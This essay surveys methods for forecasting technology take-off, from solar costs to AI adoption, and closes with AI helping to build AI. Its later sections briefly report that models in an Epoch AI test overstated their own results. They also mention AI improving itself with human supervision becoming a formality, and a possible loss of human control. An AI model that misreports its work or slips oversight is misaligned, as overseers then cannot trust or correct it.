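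Calling a technology late is also more useful when people can say what was missing and what has changed, as fusion's supporters can. In a reactor that confines plasma with magnets, the power from each cubic metre rises with roughly the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field allows about sixteen times as much power. Tape made from the ceramic superconductors of the 1980s works in stronger fields than the older wire can. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is building a test reactor near Boston around magnets made from this tape, and fusion companies have become some of the tape's largest customers. If their reactors work and can compete on price, the superconductors will have a major use some fifty years after their discovery, in a market that hardly anyone was discussing in 1987.

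## Forecasting a take-off from preparatory work: methods and record

A fair test of a forecasting method uses forecasts made before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers can imitate this by hiding the later part of a record, forecasting it from the earlier part, and measuring the errors. They have done this thousands of times with technology costs. They have tested forecasts of when a technology will take off much less, and nobody seems to have tested forecasts of its social effects in this way.

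### Extrapolating costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assume that a technology's cost changes by a roughly constant percentage each year, apart from random shocks. If y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, their basic model is

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

where μ is the average yearly change, called the drift, and n_t is that year's shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. To forecast the logarithm of cost τ years ahead, they take its latest value and add τ times the average past change.

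The error grows with the horizon for two reasons. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage raises the price by 20 per cent, later falls start from the higher price. The forecaster also has only an estimate of μ, and any mistake in it repeats every year. If the estimate uses m past yearly changes, the expected squared error, relative to the estimated variance of the yearly shocks, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

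The variance of the forecast error is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the forecast horizon in years and m is the number of past changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. The typical error at twenty years is about nine times the error at one year with five past changes, and less than six times with 33.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 products, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polyester and Japanese beer. From each possible starting year, they forecast up to twenty years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected until they let part of each year's shock carry over into the next. They chose the size of this adjustment to fit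 the errors, which guaranteed some of the agreement, although a single value had to fit all twenty horizons. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years, where there were less data.

The choice of technologies is a more serious limitation. The researchers started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically clear fall over their full record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. The test therefore measures how well trends continue among technologies that turned out to improve, which most technologies probably do not.

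Solar panels cost 82 cents a watt in 2013. The model's middle forecast for 2025 works out at about 25 cents, with a 95 per cent range from 5 cents to $1.23. The actual price was roughly 10 cents, well below the middle forecast. It fell inside the range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak evidence of the model's accuracy.

Other researchers have tested forecasts based on cumulative production, as in Wright's law, instead of time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, though Farmer and Lafond describe it as roughly tied with a steady fall in cost over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) developed similar error ranges for Wright's law. These forecasts need a figure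 for future production, so they estimate what a technology will cost if the world builds a given amount of it.

Cost forecasts also depend on what counts as the same technology, as *The structure of technological learning* (2026) points out for the electrolysers that make green hydrogen. Suppose costs fall 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, and the world has built 10 gigawatts of electrolysers, of which 1 gigawatt is a new type. Companies then build 10 gigawatts more of the new type, so its output grows elevenfold. If its makers learn only from their own type, its cost falls by 54 per cent. If they learn equally from every type, its cost falls by 20 per cent, because total output has only doubled.

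### Energy models and expert judgement

Cost extrapolation looks much better when compared with the alternatives. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of solar costs from nine teams whose models inform climate policy. On average, the teams projected that the cost of a solar installation would fall by 2.6 per cent a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected as much as 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year, or about 80 per cent over the decade, against an average projection of 23 per cent.

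Many of these models assume that costs will never fall below a set floor, but solar costs have repeatedly done so. Modellers add floors partly because, without them, falling costs and rising sales can reinforce each other until a model projects panels being installed faster than anyone could build them.

Way and colleagues tested Wright's law on solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers. For the first three, most later costs fell within the forecasts' 95 per cent ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the record was short and erratic. However, the tests used the amounts that people later installed. A forecaster in 2010 would have had to guess those amounts, and official guesses were far too low.

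Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts from such models and from experts against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The models did better overall, but every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces, that could not be seen in past data. In forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Six technologies from one sector are a small sample, and if their errors had a common cause, they are not six independent tests.

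CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes that expert judgement is often the only basis for forecasting a technology with no cost record. A newer method asks experts about the technology's design instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes how Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate each component's complexity and how much it needed adapting to each site. The researchers then assigned each component the learning rates of similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal plants, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. The result is promising, but the researchers made this check after the costs were known.

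A forecast of launch costs will provide a cleaner test. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) uses Wright's law to project that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $1,600 by 2030 and $300 by 2040. Its central scenario assumes that the payload sent to orbit keeps growing by 13.3 per cent a year, the average since 2010.

### The International Energy Agency and solar power

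The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes long-range scenarios in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. Its central scenarios for solar power were too low for many years. The first two projections below come from *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* and the third from *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), both published by pv magazine.

| Edition | Projection | What happened |
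|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 gigawatts installed in total by 2024 | The world reached this in January 2015 |
| 2015 | Yearly additions stay below the 2013 level until at least 2035 | Additions were about 140 gigawatts in 2020, several times the 2013 level |
| 2018 | Yearly additions decline to about 90 gigawatts by 2035 | Additions were 605 gigawatts in 2025 |

The 2025 figure comes from the IEA, as reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The trade body SolarPower Europe counted 664 gigawatts, according to PV Tech.

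Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, made the pattern famous with a chart that he updated each year. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains that the IEA kept raising its starting point to match the latest installations but drew a nearly flat line from there. A long series of errors in the same direction suggests a flawed method rather than bad luck.

The IEA defends its scenarios by saying they are not predictions. When a journalist raised the low solar figures in 2015, its executive director, Fatih Birol, replied that the projections reflected government support when the agency made them and would change if policies did. The agency's 2025 edition, summarised in *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, also presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast".

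This defence is partly fair, since Germany's and China's subsidies did grow after some of the projections. But policy does not explain the whole error. A fixed subsidy buys more panels as they get cheaper, so even a scenario with unchanged policies needs a good cost forecast. Birol also said that solar figures in the agency's climate-driven scenario, which assumes strong support, were "on the dot". Later growth has undermined that claim. According to an article in pv magazine by researchers at LUT University in Finland, yearly additions in the agency's 2022 net-zero scenario peak at 657 gigawatts in 2040. By SolarPower Europe's count, the world added more than that in 2025.

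Commercial analysts, who do sell forecasts, made similar mistakes. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024. PV Tech reports that they soon exceeded that range, reaching about 135 gigawatts.

The agency also publishes explicit medium-term forecasts. pv magazine USA's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the agency expected nearly 600 gigawatts of new solar capacity that year and about 3.6 terawatts (3,600 gigawatts) from 2025 to 2030. The forecast for 2025 was very close, although most of the year had already passed. Touriño Jacobo's *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026) reports the same total for 2026 to 2031. Both totals average about 600 gigawatts a year, so the agency is again forecasting a plateau. It may be right this time, now that China has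 ended its guaranteed prices.

Extending the growth curve would have produced a large error in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond noted that a simple extrapolation implied that solar would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027, though they warned that production tends to depart from exponential growth more than cost does. In 2025 solar supplied just over 8 per cent of the world's electricity, and electricity made up about 21 per cent of final energy use, so solar's share of final energy was a little under 2 per cent.

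### Tracking a threshold

A cost forecast gives a date only when combined with a level that the technology must reach. Threshold tracking follows a narrow trend, such as the performance of one kind of machine, until it meets the slower-moving record or rival that it will overtake. The forecaster writes down the required level first, so that nobody can adjust it later to fit the outcome. If the rival is ahead by a factor of G, and the two trends grow at continuous yearly rates of s and r, the time until they meet is

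T = ln(G) / (s − r)

With a tenfold gap and growth rates of 20 and 5 per cent, the trends meet in about 15 years. If the faster rate is 15 per cent, they meet in 23 years. The date is sensitive because it depends on the difference between two uncertain rates.

Farmer and Lafond calculate how uncertain it is when solar panels will become cheaper than an imaginary rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and showed no trend in cost. Solar's cost was falling by about 10 per cent a year, so it would be expected to match the rival's after 11 years. If the rival's cost never changes, their model gives solar about a 10 per cent chance of being cheaper after five years, 50 per cent after 11 and 78 per cent after 20. So even with a good record of past costs and a known threshold, the forecast date is spread over decades.

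Intercontinental missiles are the best historical case for the method, because their required range implied a speed far above the existing record. Grace suspects that observers could also have seen rockets approaching the altitude and land-speed records before they broke them. But all these examples were identified in hindsight, and nobody seems to have published a set of threshold forecasts and scored them.

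If no faster trend is approaching, a forecaster can start from a base rate. Grace found about one large, clear jump per thousand years of trend data, which implies a chance of about 2 per cent that a given trend will have one in the next twenty years. The true rate for ordinary trends is probably lower, because the survey favoured trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

Threshold tracking fails when the forecaster follows the wrong quantity, such as the speed of aeroplanes before 1919 instead of their range, or sets the threshold too low, such as at a fusion gain of 1.

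### Listing missing complements

Forecasters can also find what is holding a technology back by listing everything it needs and recording whether each item exists, is under construction, or has nobody working on it. The list below does this for a power system that runs mostly on solar energy, using figures from the IEA's 2025 edition and the earlier evidence on hydrogen projects.

| Complement | State | Evidence |
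|---|---|---|
| Panels | Exist | Factories could have made more than twice as many as the world installed in 2024 |
| Batteries for the evening | Under construction | The world added over 75 gigawatts in 2024 |
| Power lines | Under construction, but lagging | Since 2015, grid spending has grown less than half as fast as spending on generation |
| Storage from summer to winter | Mostly on paper | Batteries suit short-term needs better, and companies finish few of the hydrogen plants they announce |

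Unlike panel prices, the list explains why further price cuts in panels may have less effect than earlier ones. Slow grid construction delays the connection of new plants and forces existing ones to waste some of their output.

To get a date from such a list, the forecaster estimates when each item will be ready and takes the latest date, because the technology needs all of them. If each of four items has an 80 per cent chance of being ready within ten years, and the chances are independent, the chance that all four will be ready is only 41 per cent. The chances are usually not independent, because strong demand can speed up all the items at once, and the true figure is then higher.

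The main risk is bias in choosing what to list. People tend to describe a new technology's needs in terms of the old one. A factory owner in 1885 might have listed a motor large enough to turn the line shafts and left out the new building that would make the shafts unnecessary. Enthusiasts can forget customers and regulators, and sceptics can keep adding requirements.

An item listed as missing may also be something that another industry is already building, as happened with the graphics processors that later trained neural networks. Another item may be missing but quick to supply, like the definitions that Kevin Buzzard expected to delay a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for years.

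Nobody appears to have tested complement lists against a large set of outcomes. The lists are probably most useful for ruling out early take-off dates when an item on them takes years to build and has no substitute.

### Early signs in research and sales

Forecasters cannot apply Wright's law before production starts, but a technology can start improving earlier. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, studied 13 technologies whose cost or performance improved considerably without commercial production. They traced the gains to new materials, changes in the manufacturing process and smaller features. A forecaster can therefore plot laboratory results over time well before the first sale. The study does not show that such improvement leads to a take-off, and the case of high-temperature superconductors suggests that it may not.

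Measured improvement is probably a better sign of a coming take-off than expert enthusiasm. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* had a poor record of predicting breakthrough technologies, and suggests that its writers put too much weight on scientific advances. The paper recommends tracking the components that new products depend on, such as computer chips, which often improve rapidly for decades.

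An increase in the size of machines can be another early sign of a take-off. *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies* (Wilson, 2012) found that engineers usually experimented with many small units before building bigger ones, and that an industry's fastest growth could come up to twenty years after the increase in unit size. Because this lag varies so much, forecasters can treat larger units as a warning of a take-off but can't use them to predict a useful date.

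Once a product is on sale, forecasters can use a hazard model, as Golder and Tellis did for household durables in 1997. Its formula for the yearly chance of a take-off, h, is

h = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the underlying chance t years after launch, x is a measurement such as price relative to the launch price, and β is the strength of its effect. Suppose h is 5 per cent in each of the first three years and a price cut then raises it to 20 per cent in each of the next two. The chance of a take-off within five years is 1 − 0.95³ × 0.8², or about 45 per cent.

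In Golder and Tellis's data, the price at take-off averaged 63 per cent of the launch price, and products introduced after the Second World War took off after an average of six years. Their model predicted the date with an average error of one to two years. Because they studied products that eventually succeeded, the model is much better at estimating *when* a successful product will take off than *whether* a new one will. Forecasting take-off at launch also requires forecasting the price.

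### Predicting cost, timing and social effect

Cost is the easiest of the three to predict, provided the technology has already been improving for some years. Extrapolating cost trends has worked well in large tests, and it was more accurate than both experts and detailed energy models in the comparisons above.

To predict when a take-off will happen, forecasters have to combine a cost forecast with a threshold, a list of complements or a hazard model, each of which adds its own errors. Hazard models have the best record, but only for successful consumer goods that were already on sale. For most other technologies, a probability spread over one or two decades is more realistic than a single predicted year. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (2025) notes that growth is especially hard to project in the early stages, when few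 years of data are available, which is also when a warning would be most valuable.

None of these methods predicts social effects directly. Complement lists come closest, because they identify the people and organisations that would have to change. Totals can be more predictable than the contribution of any one technology. Researchers at LUT University, for example, checked the IEA's scenarios from 1993 to 2022 and found its projections of total energy demand largely accurate but its projections for solar power far too low.

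## What the historical cases imply for forecasts of AI

Some writers on AI cite factory electrification and expect AI to change the economy over decades, while others cite the farm horse and expect AI to replace many workers within a few years. They disagree mainly about how closely adoption will follow capability. By late 2026, AI's capabilities had grown much faster than most people had forecast, but its use at work had grown only a little faster than forecast.

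### Slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, adoption (the decision to use a product) and diffusion (the changes in organisations, laws and habits around it). They think each stage has its own speed limit and expect the economic transformation to take decades, though they give no probability.

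Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the steps depend on one another, because developers need feedback from real use before they can make further progress. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Driverless cars fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view well, since engineers had to learn on public roads what their cars could not handle. But the view does not fit mathematics well, because a computer can check a proof without feedback from users.

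Fast progress in AI models does not refute a forecast of slow adoption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had come to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood their argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will limit the pace of change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients will wait years for the new drugs unless clinical trials also become faster.

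### Sudden replacement

In *Horses*, Jones applies the lesson of chess computers and farm horses to part of his own job at Anthropic. In 2024, he and other long-serving employees answered about 4,000 questions a month from new staff. That December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, staff were asking colleagues 80 per cent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. Jones hoped that people would have the two decades he believed horses had, but he expected them to have much less time.

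Claude took over this one task very quickly, at the company that makes it, where staff know how to use it. It also increased demand for answers. At most 3,200 of Claude's monthly answers replaced a question to a colleague, so roughly nine in ten answered questions that new staff had not been asking before. The example shows how quickly AI can take over a task, but a job usually contains many tasks, and Jones says that answering questions was only part of his.

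### Continuous change and jumps

In debates about AI, "takeoff" usually means AI's rise from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, not the start of rapid sales. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that slightly weaker AI will already have transformed the economy before extremely powerful AI arrives. His test for a slow takeoff, quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is that world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Even this "slow" takeoff requires growth of 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

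AI Impacts checked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. This appears to have happened between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but at no other time. Estimates of output that long ago are little better than guesses, but the later record supports Christiano's expectation that growth accelerates gradually.

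Gradual change can still be very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. In the model, significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Christiano in 2021, expects a jump. He accepts that every powerful system will follow a slightly weaker one, but thinks the weaker one may have almost no effect on the world. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the pile of uranium and graphite was almost complete but produced hardly any power.

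*A slow takeoff might still look fast* adds that smooth technical progress could produce an abrupt rise in economic output. Suppose AI produces 1 per cent of world output, and everything else grows by 3 per cent a year. If AI's output triples every year, total output grows by 5, 9, 19, 42 and 86 per cent in successive years. A four-year doubling of total output then finishes about two months before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff just counts as slow by Christiano's test. If AI's output quadruples every year, total output grows by 6, 14, 42 and 113 per cent, and the first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling has finished, so the takeoff counts as fast. AI's growth is equally smooth in both cases, so the test measures speed more than smoothness.

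| Forecast | Expected path | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion (Narayanan and Kapoor) | AI transforms the economy over decades, even if models improve quickly | Firms in many industries hand most of their office work to AI within two or three years |
| Sudden replacement (Jones) | AI improves steadily, then takes over a kind of work within months or a few years | AI can do a whole job better and more cheaply, but employers keep hiring people for it for many years |
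| Fast but continuous change (Christiano) | World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | A one-year doubling, or a loss of human control, comes first |
| A jump (Yudkowsky) | AI has limited economic effect until it crosses a threshold | Weaker AI transforms the economy years before much stronger AI exists |

Nobody can yet settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because world output has not begun to grow unusually fast. But if extremely powerful AI is only a few years away, each year of ordinary growth leaves less time for the four-year doubling of output that Christiano predicts.

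### How fast capabilities have grown

METR, a group that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls. METR also reports the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which is h × 4^(−1/β). According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, most forecasters expected this 80 per cent length to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in April.

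Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability index and has found faster progress since 2024. Its index has risen in a fairly straight line, while METR's task lengths have grown exponentially, although both measure largely the same models. Neither scale has a natural unit, so whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the choice of scale, as with chess ratings.

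FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, shows more clearly how steady progress can look sudden. The best score rose from 2 per cent to about 41 during 2025, and reached 94 by September 2026. The ratio of right answers to wrong ones rose 34-fold in 2025 and 23-fold in the next nine months. The monthly rates were similar, and extending the 2025 rate would have given a forecast of about 90 per cent for September.

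That forecast was harder to make than it looks. OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24 per cent around the start of 2025, and the same calculation from that starting point gives only about 55 per cent. The forecaster had to decide whether o3's result was a lucky jump or part of the trend.

### Who was wrong, and by how much

The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18.

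| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
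| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None |

The forecast for mathematics comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Todd had given a similar event a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected that coming up with new ideas would be much harder for AI than solving problems with known answers.

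Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. He often forecast a rate between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, but the faster trend continued. He also did not appreciate that a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Forecasters of solar power made a similar mistake when they assumed the latest figure would stay the same.

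Another set of forecasts did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, almost exactly right. The forecasters were also close on a test of AI research tasks, but they underestimated the best results on a cybersecurity test (62 per cent forecast, 82 per cent actual) and a test of simple computer use (60 per cent forecast, 72.6 per cent actual). Their median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's for the end of 2026, even though Todd was more optimistic than most of his own panel. The choice of forecasters clearly mattered, so the claim that "almost everyone" underestimated progress is a little too strong.

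Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP and employment, but this was fairly easy to predict over such a short period. They were less accurate about particular social effects. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, most observers did not foresee the popularity of AI companions or the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users, and the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened by September 2025.

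### Use at work

Many people use AI, but most use it for only a small part of their work. In 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours, according to Narayanan's slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

Todd's figure of 5.7 per cent for the end of 2025 suggests growth, although it counts tasks and may not be directly comparable. He forecast 12 per cent by 2027, which he thinks may still be on track. If the share follows a logistic curve from 5.7 per cent at the end of 2025 to 12 per cent at the end of 2027, and eventually reaches every task, it will pass half in about 2032 and take about eleven years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. A forecaster who expects very rapid progress in capability can therefore still hold a view of adoption close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

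The logistic calculation could be wrong in either direction. AI may never be useful for some tasks, which would lower the ceiling. Better models could raise the growth rate, as happened when many household goods took off. A task counts as AI-assisted whether AI checks one sentence or does nearly all the work, so the share of AI-assisted tasks could grow slowly while the amount of work done by AI grows fast.

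Company accounts show little effect from AI so far. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports an analysis by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Flat margins alone would prove little, because competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers. Flat revenue per worker is harder to explain if AI has already made most staff much more productive. This finding is consistent with the survey in which over 80 per cent of executives reported no effect on productivity, but both results could also come from the early part of a J-curve.

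### AI that helps to build AI

Earlier technologies also helped produce their successors. Steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers use computers to design computer chips. But people still did the inventing. If AI can take over that work, its progress could accelerate in a way that electricity's did not.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote code and documents themselves until 2023, then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write entire files. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company based this estimate on ratings by its own models.

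If the ratio of Claude-led work to other work kept growing at that rate, Claude's share would pass 90 per cent by February 2027. Two measurements are too few to support such a forecast, especially because Anthropic probably handed over the easiest work first.

Leading a quarter of the work also need not make research much faster. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

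1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, a project goes only about 1.35 times as fast if AI does 26 per cent of the work a hundred times faster. At 90 per cent it goes about 9 times as fast, and at 99 per cent about 50 times. The law therefore supports both sides of the argument, because a few tasks that are hard to automate can hold back progress for a long time, but most of the acceleration comes late, when AI takes over the last of them.

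Two experiments suggest that some of these tasks remained difficult in 2026. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The original researchers rejected both papers the agents produced. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half their budget for AI use unspent.

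Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan are known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development, although they recruited collaborators who disagreed. A better system for managing the agents' time and budget might have fixed some of the failures without a better model.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) used a more measurable goal. It tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 2 per cent, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their results do not show how well they could have invented it.

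These failures are compatible with Anthropic's 26 per cent. Much research and development consists of writing code, running experiments and fixing faults, and an agent can often check whether it has succeeded at these tasks. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. That gap may not last, since Todd expected a similar one in mathematics and AI closed it within about a year. However, a new training method takes longer to check than a proof because someone has to fund the experiments.

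In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes that AI would break with earlier technological revolutions if it materially improved its own training or deployment without human oversight. Claude's work at Anthropic does not meet that condition, because people still supervise it. But supervision could become a formality as AI does more of the work, so forecasters should also measure how often supervisors change or reject what it produces.

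### Ready substitutes and missing complements

The comparison with electrification is weakest for uses of AI that need nothing new, such as asking a chatbot questions on a phone or computer the user already owns. These uses fit well with Bento and Wilson's finding that ready substitutes have shorter formative phases. The formative phase lasted about three years if measured from the first sales of access to GPT-3 in 2020 to January 2023, when ChatGPT had reached roughly 2 per cent of the world's internet users. That is shorter than any of the 16 phases Bento and Wilson measured. But the phase lasted more than twenty years if counted from the 1990s, when banks were already using neural networks to read cheques.

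The same finding helps explain Jones's example. New employees could ask Claude instead of a colleague without buying equipment or changing how anyone else worked. Other tasks that consist of answering written requests may shift to AI just as quickly once it is good enough, provided that mistakes do little harm and the employer doesn't need anyone's permission.

Applying the finding to whole jobs or industries would be a mistake. The length of a formative phase has little bearing on how much users later reorganise. For a student who wants an explanation, an AI model can be a ready substitute for existing sources, but the same model can need years of preparation in a hospital, where doctors must test it, connect it to patient records and settle who is responsible for its errors. Even ordinary computing required firms to reshape their administration (IMF, 2025).

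Chips and electricity are also harder to supply than software. In 2025 Jones put global spending on AI data centres at the equivalent of 2 per cent of American GDP and said it had been steadily doubling. If it doubled every year, it would reach 32 per cent after four years. Spending growth would have to slow before then unless AI raised output enough to pay for it. Better methods could get more out of each chip, so progress might not slow as much as spending growth.

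The hardest question is whether AI could do the reorganising itself. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If it can, new firms could build their operations around AI from the start and take customers from older ones, much as new cotton mills in North Carolina opened with electric motors while older mills kept their steam engines. This competition could bring change much faster than reorganisation within existing firms. But the new firms would still have to get chips, electricity and licences, and persuade customers to trust them. Winning that trust may be harder for AI firms than it was for the electric mills, because people buying cotton cloth did not care what powered the looms.
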